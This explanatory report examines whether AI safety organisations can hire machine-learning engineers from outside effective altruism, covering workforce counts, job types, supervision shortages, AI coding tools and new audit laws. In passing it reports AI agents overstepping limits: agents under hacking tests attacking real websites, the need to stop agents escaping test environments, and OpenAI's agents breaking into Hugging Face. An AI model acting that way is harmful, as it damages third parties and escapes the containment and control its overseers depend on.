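# Hiring machine-learning engineers from outside effective altruism for AI safety organisations

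## The organisations, the jobs and the community that has staffed them

AI safety is the effort to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence. People might use a model to help make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and AI systems themselves might act on goals that their developers never intended. Much of the work consists of experiments that run on custom software. Someone has to write the programs that put thousands of test questions to a model, keep the computing cluster running and build the tools researchers use to read the results.

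AI safety organisations employ engineers as well as researchers. They have recruited much of their staff through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, and through the communities around it. Most machine-learning engineers have no connection to EA or those communities. People in the field have debated since at least 2021 whether these engineers could fill the field's junior and general engineering jobs.

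### Four kinds of employer

An *AI safety organisation* is a nonprofit, a government institute, a company or a team within an AI company whose main work is reducing serious risks from AI.

The teams within AI companies belong mostly to *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) put Anthropic's safety staff at 119. Anthropic called the figure far too low but did not give its own.

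METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. It had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, spoke to Business Insider, according to Business Standard. Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, or about $2 million for each of those 35 employees.

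The usual example of a government institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after their release. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, additional policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in all, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's figure unless the newspaper counted only technical staff. The institute is likely to grow, since the government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Public employers also face constraints that more funding does not remove. GovInsider's *Building resilience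 against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff, and security clearance rules that can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions.

Finally, some firms hope to make a profit from safety work. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops tools for examining what goes on inside AI models, had about 29 full-time staff in September 2025. Many such firms have only three or four people.

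All four kinds of employer have *general engineering posts*: jobs building software, infrastructure or experiments where someone else sets the direction. The "Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio" post that the AI Security Institute advertised in October 2026 probably fits this description closely. A *research engineer* builds and runs machine-learning experiments, often alongside research scientists, and may either have a general engineering post or have a large say in which experiments to run.

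### Effective altruism as a recruiting channel

Effective altruism took shape around Oxford at the end of the 2000s, and its early members mostly wanted to know which charities did the most good per pound. Some came to think that preventing a global catastrophe could matter more than any ordinary charity, and they ranked advanced AI high among the possible causes when few people elsewhere were working on that risk. The movement then built institutions that worked as a recruiting channel, whether or not anyone planned it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity started in 2011, recommended AI safety to its readers and listed vacancies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), funded new safety organisations and the courses and fellowships that prepared people to join them. Employers and candidates met at EA Global conferences. A student could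 hear the case for AI safety at a university group, take career advice, win a grant to study for some months and meet a future employer at a conference, without answering an ordinary job advert.

Hiring from the effective altruism community was convenient for small employers because candidates already knew the field's ideas, and someone on staff often knew the candidates. But this approach reaches only people in that community, who are a small part of the engineering workforce.

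It is hard to say how far the channel still dominates, partly because people draw the community's boundary in different places. In an online exchange about METR, someone involved in its hiring wrote that only around two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. A critic who read the staff list recognised about half the names as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. They can both be right, since a person can spend years on the field's courses and side projects while earning a living elsewhere. For the hiring question, an *outside engineer* is one who did not come to AI safety through EA or the communities and programmes close to it, so someone with six years of side projects and no safety job is not an outsider. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer hires from top PhD programmes, along with some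 infrastructure contractors whom METR moved into full-time roles. The contractors sound like outside engineers, but they could also have EA connections, and METR does not say whether they do.

### How many people work in the field

The fullest recent count is Stephen McAleese's, from September 2025. He found AI safety organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. His total was roughly 1,100, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 three years earlier. The curve he fitted to his data shows the technical workforce growing by 21% a year.

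McAleese guessed these figures from public websites, and people who worked at the listed organisations corrected some upward and others downward. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, thought 18 was closer than his figure of 10. Someone from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence suggested that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he had counted there worked on the relevant risks. He also listed Apart Research, a research nonprofit, twice among the technical organisations, once with 10 people and once with 40. A larger problem is that he counted only people at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, which leaves out university researchers who work on the same problems under another label. Several Chinese groups are also missing.

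A second estimate covers the frontier labs and is the source of the figure of 119 for Anthropic. When the labs would not give Olson their numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint reports that it found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that this was too low but again declined to supply a better figure. xAI did not reply.

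The objection deserves some weight, because scraping misses people who say little about their jobs in public. But Glass.ai also counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's complaint was also partly about definition. It said that safety ran through all its key teams and was not confined to one department. On that view, an engineer who makes the training software more reliable could count as safety staff, and searching LinkedIn would not settle whether she should.

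McAleese counted about 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including governance staff. Glass.ai counted 373 at those three labs and xAI, more than three times as many. Six months of hiring between the two counts cannot plausibly explain the gap, so most of it must come from different definitions of safety work. Replacing McAleese's lab figures with Glass.ai's would bring the total for the whole field to nearly 1,400. That is only a rough estimate because it mixes two methods, but a total between one and two thousand seems reasonable.

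Neither count separates engineers from researchers and managers, so the number of general engineering posts is unknown, but it can't be very large. At 21% annual growth, a technical workforce of 600 adds about 125 people a year, including researchers, and also has to replace those who leave. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 roughly four years later. Even a modest number of outside engineers could therefore make a real difference to safety organisations with little effect on the wider labour market.

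### How the question arose in 2021

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a surprisingly capable and versatile language model. Safety researchers, who had mostly reasoned about future systems, could now run experiments on a capable one. These experiments required engineering skills that few of them had invested in. In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic, then a new company, told a largely effective-altruist readership that the company's safety work was short of "aligned engineering talent". He added that several other safety organisations felt the same.

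"Aligned" in that phrase refers to the engineer's commitment to the organisation's purpose (*mission alignment*), not to the goals of an AI system. It is not entirely clear how much mission alignment Jones required. He listed caring about AI safety as nice to have rather than as a hard requirement, but he also routinely asked engineers for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a well-considered answer.

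Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs safety experiments, answered questions about its jobs in 2021. It said that it would like to pay competitive salaries to hire people from outside EA for appropriate roles, "because almost all the talent is non-EA", but that it had not yet decided how.

Both statements date from when the field was less than half its present size, and neither shows what Anthropic or Redwood is short of now. Barnes's complaint about hiring at METR was about researchers who can evaluate frontier models, so although it sounds like Jones's, it is weak evidence that METR lacks general engineers.

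### Hiring as a chain

Jones and Redwood were also proposing different remedies. Jones was trying to persuade engineers who already cared about AI safety that they were good enough to apply. Redwood was thinking about engineers who might come only if the pay was right. One way to keep such proposals apart is to write hiring as a chain of multiplications:

hires = pool × share who know of the job × share who would apply × share who pass × share who accept

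The pool is everyone who might plausibly do the work, and each share is a percentage of the people left after the previous step. In an invented example, with numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, the pool is 100,000 engineers. If 10% know of the job, that leaves 10,000. If 5% of those would apply, there are 500 applications. If 1% of the applicants pass, the employer makes five offers, and if half of the offers succeed, it averages 2.5 hires per round, or five over two rounds.

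100,000 × 10% × 5% × 1% × 50% = 2.5

Doubling any one factor doubles the number of hires. An employer ends up with five hires if twice as many engineers hear of the job or if twice as many accept an offer, though acceptance would then be at 100% and could rise no further. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which factor is easiest to increase.

A hiring process can have a 1% pass rate without any single stage being harsh. According to METR's *Careers* page, its process usually combines some of the following: a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days. If an employer uses five stages and 40% of the candidates who reach each stage pass it, about 1% pass all five. METR's contractors took a shorter route. They already knew of the organisation, and METR had seen their work before it offered them permanent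 jobs.

The factors in the doubling rule are not independent, so doubling one may not double the number of hires. Suppose the employer advertises more widely and raises the share of engineers who know of the job from 10% to 20%. The 10,000 engineers who have just heard of it are unlikely to resemble the first 10,000, who probably knew of it because they were interested. Say only 1% of the newcomers apply, and only 0.5% of those applicants pass because fewer of them have worked on anything similar. The advertising then brings 100 more applications, half an offer and a quarter of a hire. Total hires rise from 2.5 to 2.75 rather than doubling to five, and staff have to read 600 applications instead of 500.

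Engineers outside the community may instead be less interested but better at the job, since many of the most experienced ones have never attended an EA conference. If 1% of the newcomers apply but 5% of those applicants pass, the advertising adds five offers and 2.5 hires, and the doubling rule holds. To decide whether to recruit more widely, an employer therefore needs the rates among people it does not yet reach, because the average rates among present applicants may not apply to them. Those rates are much harder to find.

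The chain also leaves out the number of vacancies. An employer with one post to fill hires the best candidate, so a larger pool gives it a better engineer but not more engineers. The pass rate falls as applications rise, because the employer ranks candidates as well as checking them against a fixed standard. This matters in a field of small organisations. The AI Security Institute, one of the larger employers, had eight openings on its job board in October 2026, and at least four were standing invitations to express interest.

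## What engineering posts exist, and why few of them are junior

"Engineer" covers at least five kinds of work in AI safety, ranging from tasks familiar to anyone who has kept a web service running to tasks that exist only inside frontier labs.

### The work

Some engineers build tools for evaluating models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can repair a broken web server without help. An engineer writes the task and packages it so that it always starts in the same state. She builds an *agent*, a program that lets the model type commands and read the results. She runs it on the task a hundred times and writes another program to score the attempts. She also arranges for human professionals to try the task, since a model's success rate is more informative if readers know that the repair takes a person four hours. When METR, a nonprofit, had about 20 staff, it advertised for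 a *Senior Software Engineer* to do most of this work. The job was to build suites of tasks, run them reliably at scale, monitor their quality and develop agents to test frontier models.

Infrastructure engineers look after the computing systems that researchers use. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit with more than 40 staff and an office in Berkeley, wants engineers to maintain the graphics processors that run its experiments. It also wants them to build tools for *fine-tuning* the largest open-weight models, which means downloading a model's parameters and training it further. This is probably the AI safety engineering work closest to what engineers at ordinary technology companies already do.

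Research engineers run the experiments themselves. At FAR.AI they implement machine-learning algorithms, analyse the results and are named as authors on the papers. They can also propose new directions, so the post can grow beyond general engineering.

Security engineers protect model parameters and confidential data from theft. They must now also keep AI agents from escaping the systems built to test them. During 2026, agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Evaluators who test agents for dangerous skills therefore need someone who can build a test environment that reliably contains them.

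Finally, labs need engineers to put safety methods into products. A research team might show that a filter catches most questions about making nerve agents. Before the filter goes into a product, engineers have to make sure it does not also block chemistry homework or make the model worse at writing code. MATS, a programme that places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, reported after interviews in late 2025 that people cannot learn this work outside a frontier lab. The work takes senior skills, which engineers usually acquire over years in industry, and labs mostly fill the posts with engineers they already employ.

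Internal hiring may help engineers from outside EA. Someone who knows nobody in EA can join a lab through its ordinary recruitment, work on its billing system, and move to a safety team two years later. Internal hiring mainly shuts out people coming from fellowships, who have never seen the lab's code. However, MATS gives no figure for how many engineers made such a move, so it is hard to know how common this route is.

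### What the adverts ask for

METR asked for at least seven years of professional experience and deep expertise in a particular style of Python programming, though it would accept open-source projects or a portfolio as equivalent evidence. It listed extras, such as cloud infrastructure and data engineering, and said that nobody would have them all. Above all it wanted "a founder's mindset", and it did not ask applicants to know anything about AI risk.

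FAR.AI requires significant experience in software engineering or in applying machine learning, knowledge of a language such as Python, and being "results-oriented and motivated by impactful research". It prefers, but doesn't require, experience with machine-learning libraries and distributed systems. It encourages strong software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply, as well as academics who have never worked in industry.

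On paper, both posts are open to outsiders, but they differ greatly in how much help a new person gets. FAR.AI recruits at varying levels of seniority and promises mentoring through code review, pair programming and regular one-to-one meetings. METR wanted someone who would find and fix problems in its research workflows and help decide the platform's design. A capable engineer two years out of university might manage at FAR.AI but would probably struggle in METR's post.

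Two adverts are a small sample. Neither is for a security or product post, and both appear to date from 2025 or earlier. An advert also mostly affects who applies, and interviewers can weigh other things, as Andy Jones did at Anthropic in 2021 with his question about AI and the future. The requirements don't mention AI risk, which is good evidence that an outsider can apply, but weaker evidence that she will do as well as an insider with the same skills.

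The adverts help to distinguish people who are junior in software from people who are new to AI safety. METR's seven-year minimum excludes a recent graduate who has spent three years in AI safety reading groups, but not an engineer with ten years at a bank who is new to AI safety. Much of the talk about how hard it is for juniors to enter the field concerns people like the graduate, and may not apply to experienced outsiders.

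### Why research came to need experienced engineers

Jones's appeal for engineers rested on the argument that research had changed. In the traditional picture, a researcher writes a rough prototype to see if an idea works, then hands it to engineers to clean up. The prototype might be a thousand lines of code, and it does not have to be good because only the researcher will use it.

Jones thought that large language models had ended this division of labour. Even a rough prototype of an experiment on such a model is a serious engineering problem, because it needs a great deal of custom software. Projects run from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. He suggested that people wondering whether to apply ask themselves if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one.

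His evidence was anecdotal. The GPT-3 paper lists two engineers as its first authors. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs that show how a model improves as it trains, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. He also thought the traditional picture harmed engineers who believed it, because they applied for research posts, where employers judged them on the things they were worst at.

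Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to make engineers feel wanted, but his argument is still convincing for organisations that train or modify large models. It applies less well to a small nonprofit that queries someone else's model over the internet, because a short script can accomplish a lot there.

As the software grew, beginners' work also needed more checking, a consequence Jones did not spell out. A self-contained prototype is a good first task because a mistake in it wastes only the beginner's time. In a shared codebase of a million lines, the same mistake can spoil a colleague's experiment, so someone experienced has to read the new code before it goes in.

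### What employers told the interviewers

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (an online handle), Carson Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people about what AI safety organisations needed. The interviewees included senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours, and the interviewers promised everyone anonymity.

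They sorted researchers into three types. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results. *Connectors* come up with new research directions, and *amplifiers* manage people and projects. The ranking of needs differed by employer:

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
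| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The table may understate the demand for machine-learning engineers, who appear by name in only one row. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, objected in a comment that one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. yams replied that a research engineer was pretty much an iterator with different technical requirements. If that is right, most of the demand for iterators is also demand for a kind of engineer.

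yams and colleagues found that virtually every role at a frontier lab required very strong software skills, and that many developers could be overwhelmed by such a large codebase. They thought organisations could hire iterators from the general labour market, but that newcomers might need six months or more to learn the specialist material. Somebody has to employ or fund them while they learn.

When MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, the difficulty had grown. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations could not absorb them without more senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore hired people who could contribute at once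 with little supervision. They also relied heavily on references from people they trusted, because a bad hire would take up supervision they could not spare.

A lack of supervisors was only part of the explanation. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people but could not do so because of internal headcount rules.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people who could own and lead a piece of work independently. BlueDot's composite profile describes an engineer who makes good decisions about the design of complex systems, has shipped high-quality code in a demanding environment, can turn vague requirements into working software in an unfamiliar setting, and can help junior colleagues when they get stuck. These employers, all with fewer than 50 staff, seem to want new hires to help supervise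 others from early on.

BlueDot's managers did not require years of experience in AI safety, because so few people have it. They would accept someone who cared about AI risk and had a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. An experienced outsider could therefore qualify where a junior with a long history in the community might not.

None of this is strong evidence. The three sets of interviews total about 65 conversations, and some organisations quite possibly appear in more than one set. MATS chose whom to approach using its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman calls the later study a synthesis of impressions. Asking existing organisations what they need also introduces an obvious bias, which one reader of the 2024 study compared to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

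MATS and BlueDot also train candidates, so they have some interest in finding that employers want what they teach. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is context, meaning a working knowledge of the field, and recommends its own free 30-hour course as the way to get it, so that conclusion deserves some suspicion. The shortage of supervisors is easier to believe, because it is awkward for a programme like MATS to report that employers have no room for many of the people it trains.

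### The arithmetic of supervision

An invented example shows why a shortage of supervisors can persist. A field has 100 senior staff, who each supervise two juniors. After two years, half of the juniors have become senior, the others have left or settled into work that needs no close supervision, and all the original seniors remain.

seniors after two years = seniors now × (1 + juniors per senior × share who become senior)

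100 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 200

The number of senior staff has doubled. If each senior supervises only one junior, the field gets half as many new seniors:

100 × (1 + 1 × 0.5) = 150

The difference compounds if the pattern continues. The field with two juniors per senior has 400 senior staff after four years and 800 after six, while the field with one junior per senior has 225 and then about 340. Employers who train fewer people because they are short of senior staff will still be short of them later.

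They should not necessarily all take on more juniors, because worse supervision can leave the field with fewer seniors. Suppose each senior supervises three juniors, but so badly that only a quarter of them become senior. Then 100 seniors become 175, fewer than with two juniors each, although the field has paid and supervised 100 more juniors. The number of new seniors is the number of juniors multiplied by the share who succeed, and MATS's interviewees worried about the trade-off between the two.

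Each employer also has a reason to train fewer people than would be best for the field. If each junior takes up a fifth of a senior's week, 100 seniors with two juniors each lose the equivalent of 40 full-time seniors. An evaluator with a report due before a model's release next month would feel that loss immediately. The benefit comes two years later, when the juniors have become senior, and it may go to another organisation that has hired them.

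Hiring experienced outsiders could shorten this process. In the example with one junior per senior, hiring 50 experienced engineers from other industries over the two years would bring the total from 150 to 200, the same total as doubling the number of juniors would. This works only if the newcomers can supervise juniors. They often could in general engineering, since reviewing code requires knowing far more about software than about AI risk. They would be less help to a junior who needs to learn which experiments are worth running.

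Managers may matter even more. Interviewees repeatedly told yams and colleagues that they wanted something like fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. yams estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. If so, an organisation might create more junior posts by hiring one engineering manager than by raising money for five juniors. The study found that the wider labour market had plenty of suitable amplifiers, and that organisations often hired amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety.

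In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described managers as its most important hire and said it was struggling to find them. It wanted people who had worked in a research or engineering setting, enjoyed managing and were enthusiastic about both the team's research and its mission. Each condition is reasonable, but together they rule out most managers in the wider market.

### What AI coding tools change

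Much junior engineering work consists of tasks that someone else has already specified, and AI systems have become good at those. In MATS's later interviews, some teams at frontier labs said their working methods had completely changed in three years. They were moving towards agents that build a whole feature on their own. Interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical execution and more for people who can judge which research to do and direct AI systems.

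They also thought that the tools helped senior engineers much more than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when the AI has designed something badly and tells it what to change. A junior engineer may accept the code because it runs, and the team has to rewrite it months later. In evaluation work the damage can be harder to see. If an AI-written scoring program wrongly marks a correct repair as a failure, the program still runs, but the model looks less capable than it is.

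MATS's interviewees were guessing about the future, and the 2024 study found no consensus in predictions about future needs. When a reader asked how well that study had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). The junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and the junior share of all technical staff had fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. Managers had begun to discuss the declining need for juniors in January 2026, weeks after MATS finished its interviews.

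However, the junior share of hires can fall without the number of juniors hired falling, and technical hiring at Anthropic was still growing. If a company goes from 100 technical hires to 300 while the junior share drops from 27% to 9%, it hires 27 juniors both times. AI is also only one possible cause, because a company that attracts a growing number of experienced applicants might favour them anyway. In the study, only about one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software engineering, gave AI as a reason for cutting back their hiring.

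The study's finding about attention may be more important for small safety organisations. By August 2026, Anthropic employees' agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research departments. People could not keep up with the output. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

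So reviewing agents' code takes up scarce senior time that could go to juniors. In the arithmetic above, a senior who spends a day a week reviewing a junior's code has a 50% chance of gaining a senior colleague after two years. Spending that day on an agent's code instead produces more code this week, but nobody to share the reviewing with later. An employer under pressure will often choose the agent. Agents may be much better in two years, in which case that choice will have been right.

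METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the tools are improving. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considered that number very uncertain.

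According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's findings at length, Anthropic's research was moving faster mainly because AI assisted the staff. People still directed the work, and few contributions were fully autonomous. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much more dramatic estimate from Anthropic's staff. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered informal polls with little thought. It also pointed out that speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, while meetings, decisions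 and waiting for experiments fill the other half and take as long as before. The project then takes about 54% of its former time, which makes it less than twice as fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. The underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in messier work.

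METR did not study hiring either, so its findings bear only indirectly on junior posts. Employers have traditionally given beginners well-specified, easily checked tasks, and AI models have improved fastest at these. That makes the lower end of MATS's range of two to five years look more plausible than the upper end, and at Anthropic even two years may be too long. Other employers will probably lag behind, because Anthropic's gains came from unreleased models that a nonprofit could not use. The delay may not be very long, since METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are also improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research.

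Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, is more hopeful about newcomers. He has seen relatively new engineers overtake people who are probably better programmers and have programmed for much longer, according to Infobae's *Anthropic eliminó las entrevistas de programación porque Claude resuelve mejor las pruebas* (2026). Two recent arrivals built a prototype of a graphical interface for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in a weekend, and a public version came out about eight days later. Rieseberg argues that if writing code takes little effort, a beginner with a good idea doesn't need to wait for permission.

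Rieseberg and MATS's interviewees may be describing different work. A team can quickly find out whether people like a product prototype and can throw it away, whereas an evaluation can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. It is also unclear how junior Rieseberg's engineers were, since someone new to Anthropic may have worked elsewhere for several years.

An example from safety work is the investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices to find out what had happened. There was far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident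 or missing key details. The agents let three people attempt the job, but only because those people were experienced enough to catch some of the errors.

### The demand for auditors

New laws, by contrast, are creating work for which there are not enough people. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, an outside party must check every year whether each company has followed its safety plan. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, but there is no licence, register or disciplinary body for them.

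California has instead started by regulating the auditors. Two laws from September 2026 set up a mandatory register from 2029 and a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. The governor has since moved some deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts to consider whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies.

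Some evaluators already place staff inside AI developers by agreement. METR has six people at Anthropic. Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR has only around 35 staff, so placing teams of six at six developers would occupy all of them and leave nobody to build the tests.

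Six may also be too few. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a round-up of reactions in Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Security firms like Krell's could profit from a bigger market for audits, but the comparison is fair, because the investigators at OpenAI had already found that a handful of people could not read everything.

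The work has two parts that suit different people. One is checking whether a company kept its own written promises, such as running the tests it described on the version of the model it released and reporting the incidents it was supposed to. The Korea Times argues that the large accounting firms know how to do this kind of audit and will hire technical staff to help, though they have yet to build frontier expertise into their methods. These firms have also long trained graduates by having them check evidence against a written standard. If these laws create any junior posts, they may well be at accounting firms rather than at the existing safety organisations.

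The other part is testing the models and safeguards, which takes the skills that METR and FAR.AI already recruit for. Mother Jones reports that METR thinks evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anyone with that access has to find their way around an enormous, unfamiliar codebase, often in a few weeks. The 2024 study predicted that many developers would be overwhelmed in this situation.

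Independence rules narrow the pool of candidates further. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the labs that build them, but gives no count. The labs also keep hiring outside experts, which Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares to the revolving door between regulators and industry. California bars auditors from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Illinois forbids developers to use auditors with whom they share a financial interest, which could exclude evaluation organisations that have research relationships with the labs. An experienced engineer from a bank or a hospital system has none of these ties, which may be an advantage of recruiting from outside.

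It is unclear how many such jobs there will be. The Illinois requirement may not survive, because the White House issued an order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI. Nobody has settled who will pay for evaluators, either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed a viable business model (report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

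If the Illinois audits begin in 2028, organisations have little time to train people for them. A junior who starts at the beginning of 2027 and takes two years to become senior will not be ready until 2029. The first auditors will have to be people who are already experienced engineers or evaluators, and the evaluators are busy.

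## How many outside engineers might apply

The number of outside engineers who might apply depends on whether the job requires experience in machine-learning research or the ability to write good software. Official US statistics are of limited help because they have no separate category for machine-learning engineers, who are counted as software developers, data scientists or computer research scientists.

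### Counting the pool

The mailing list for an AI Impacts survey gives a rough figure for people with research experience. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The project emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results. The addresses belonged to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal.

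That list is a poor match for the people who might take an engineering job. It includes students and professors who don't want to become engineers, and some people AI Impacts invited by mistake. It leaves out engineers who don't publish, including many at frontier labs, which have published less and less at these venues.

Even so, 20,000 is much larger than the number of jobs. At its recent growth rate, the technical safety workforce adds about 125 people a year. If a tenth of the existing 600 staff also leave each year, employers need another 60, for a total of about 185 hires a year, or less than 1% of the list.

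However, the list shrinks quickly when an employer has a particular job to fill. Suppose a quarter of these researchers have enough engineering experience, 30% of those can work where the job is, and 10% of those would change jobs this year. Only 0.75% of the list would remain. These shares are invented, but none is absurdly low.

20,000 × 25% × 30% × 10% = 150

That leaves fewer people than the whole field would hire in a year, and some of them would not want to work on safety.

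The estimate is much higher for posts that don't require research experience. The United States has well over a million software developers, and applying the same three shares to a million of them leaves 7,500. If only one in ten of those could fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library, which was roughly Andy Jones's test in 2021, there would still be 750. An employer may gain more candidates by checking whether a post needs machine-learning research than by advertising it to more researchers. METR had already taken this step in its advert for a senior software engineer.

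### Juniors are easier to find than seniors

The wider labour market currently has a surplus of the people safety organisations find hardest to absorb. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records up to June 2026 to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three fifths it had grown by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

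Older workers in the exposed occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% there.

Companies produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing them. Both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across all age groups. Many recent graduates are therefore looking for work, while experienced engineers are staying in their jobs. A senior engineer with a secure job may also be reluctant to leave when few other companies are hiring.

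The 19% covers a broad group of occupations that includes customer service as well as software development, so it doesn't measure the shortfall for machine-learning engineers. It also doesn't show how many young engineers are available, since some will have found other work or gone back to university. The sample covers start-ups poorly because it includes few firms with under ten employees and only firms that existed throughout the period. For example, it leaves out a graduate who joined an AI company founded in 2024.

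Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it caused any. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
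| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

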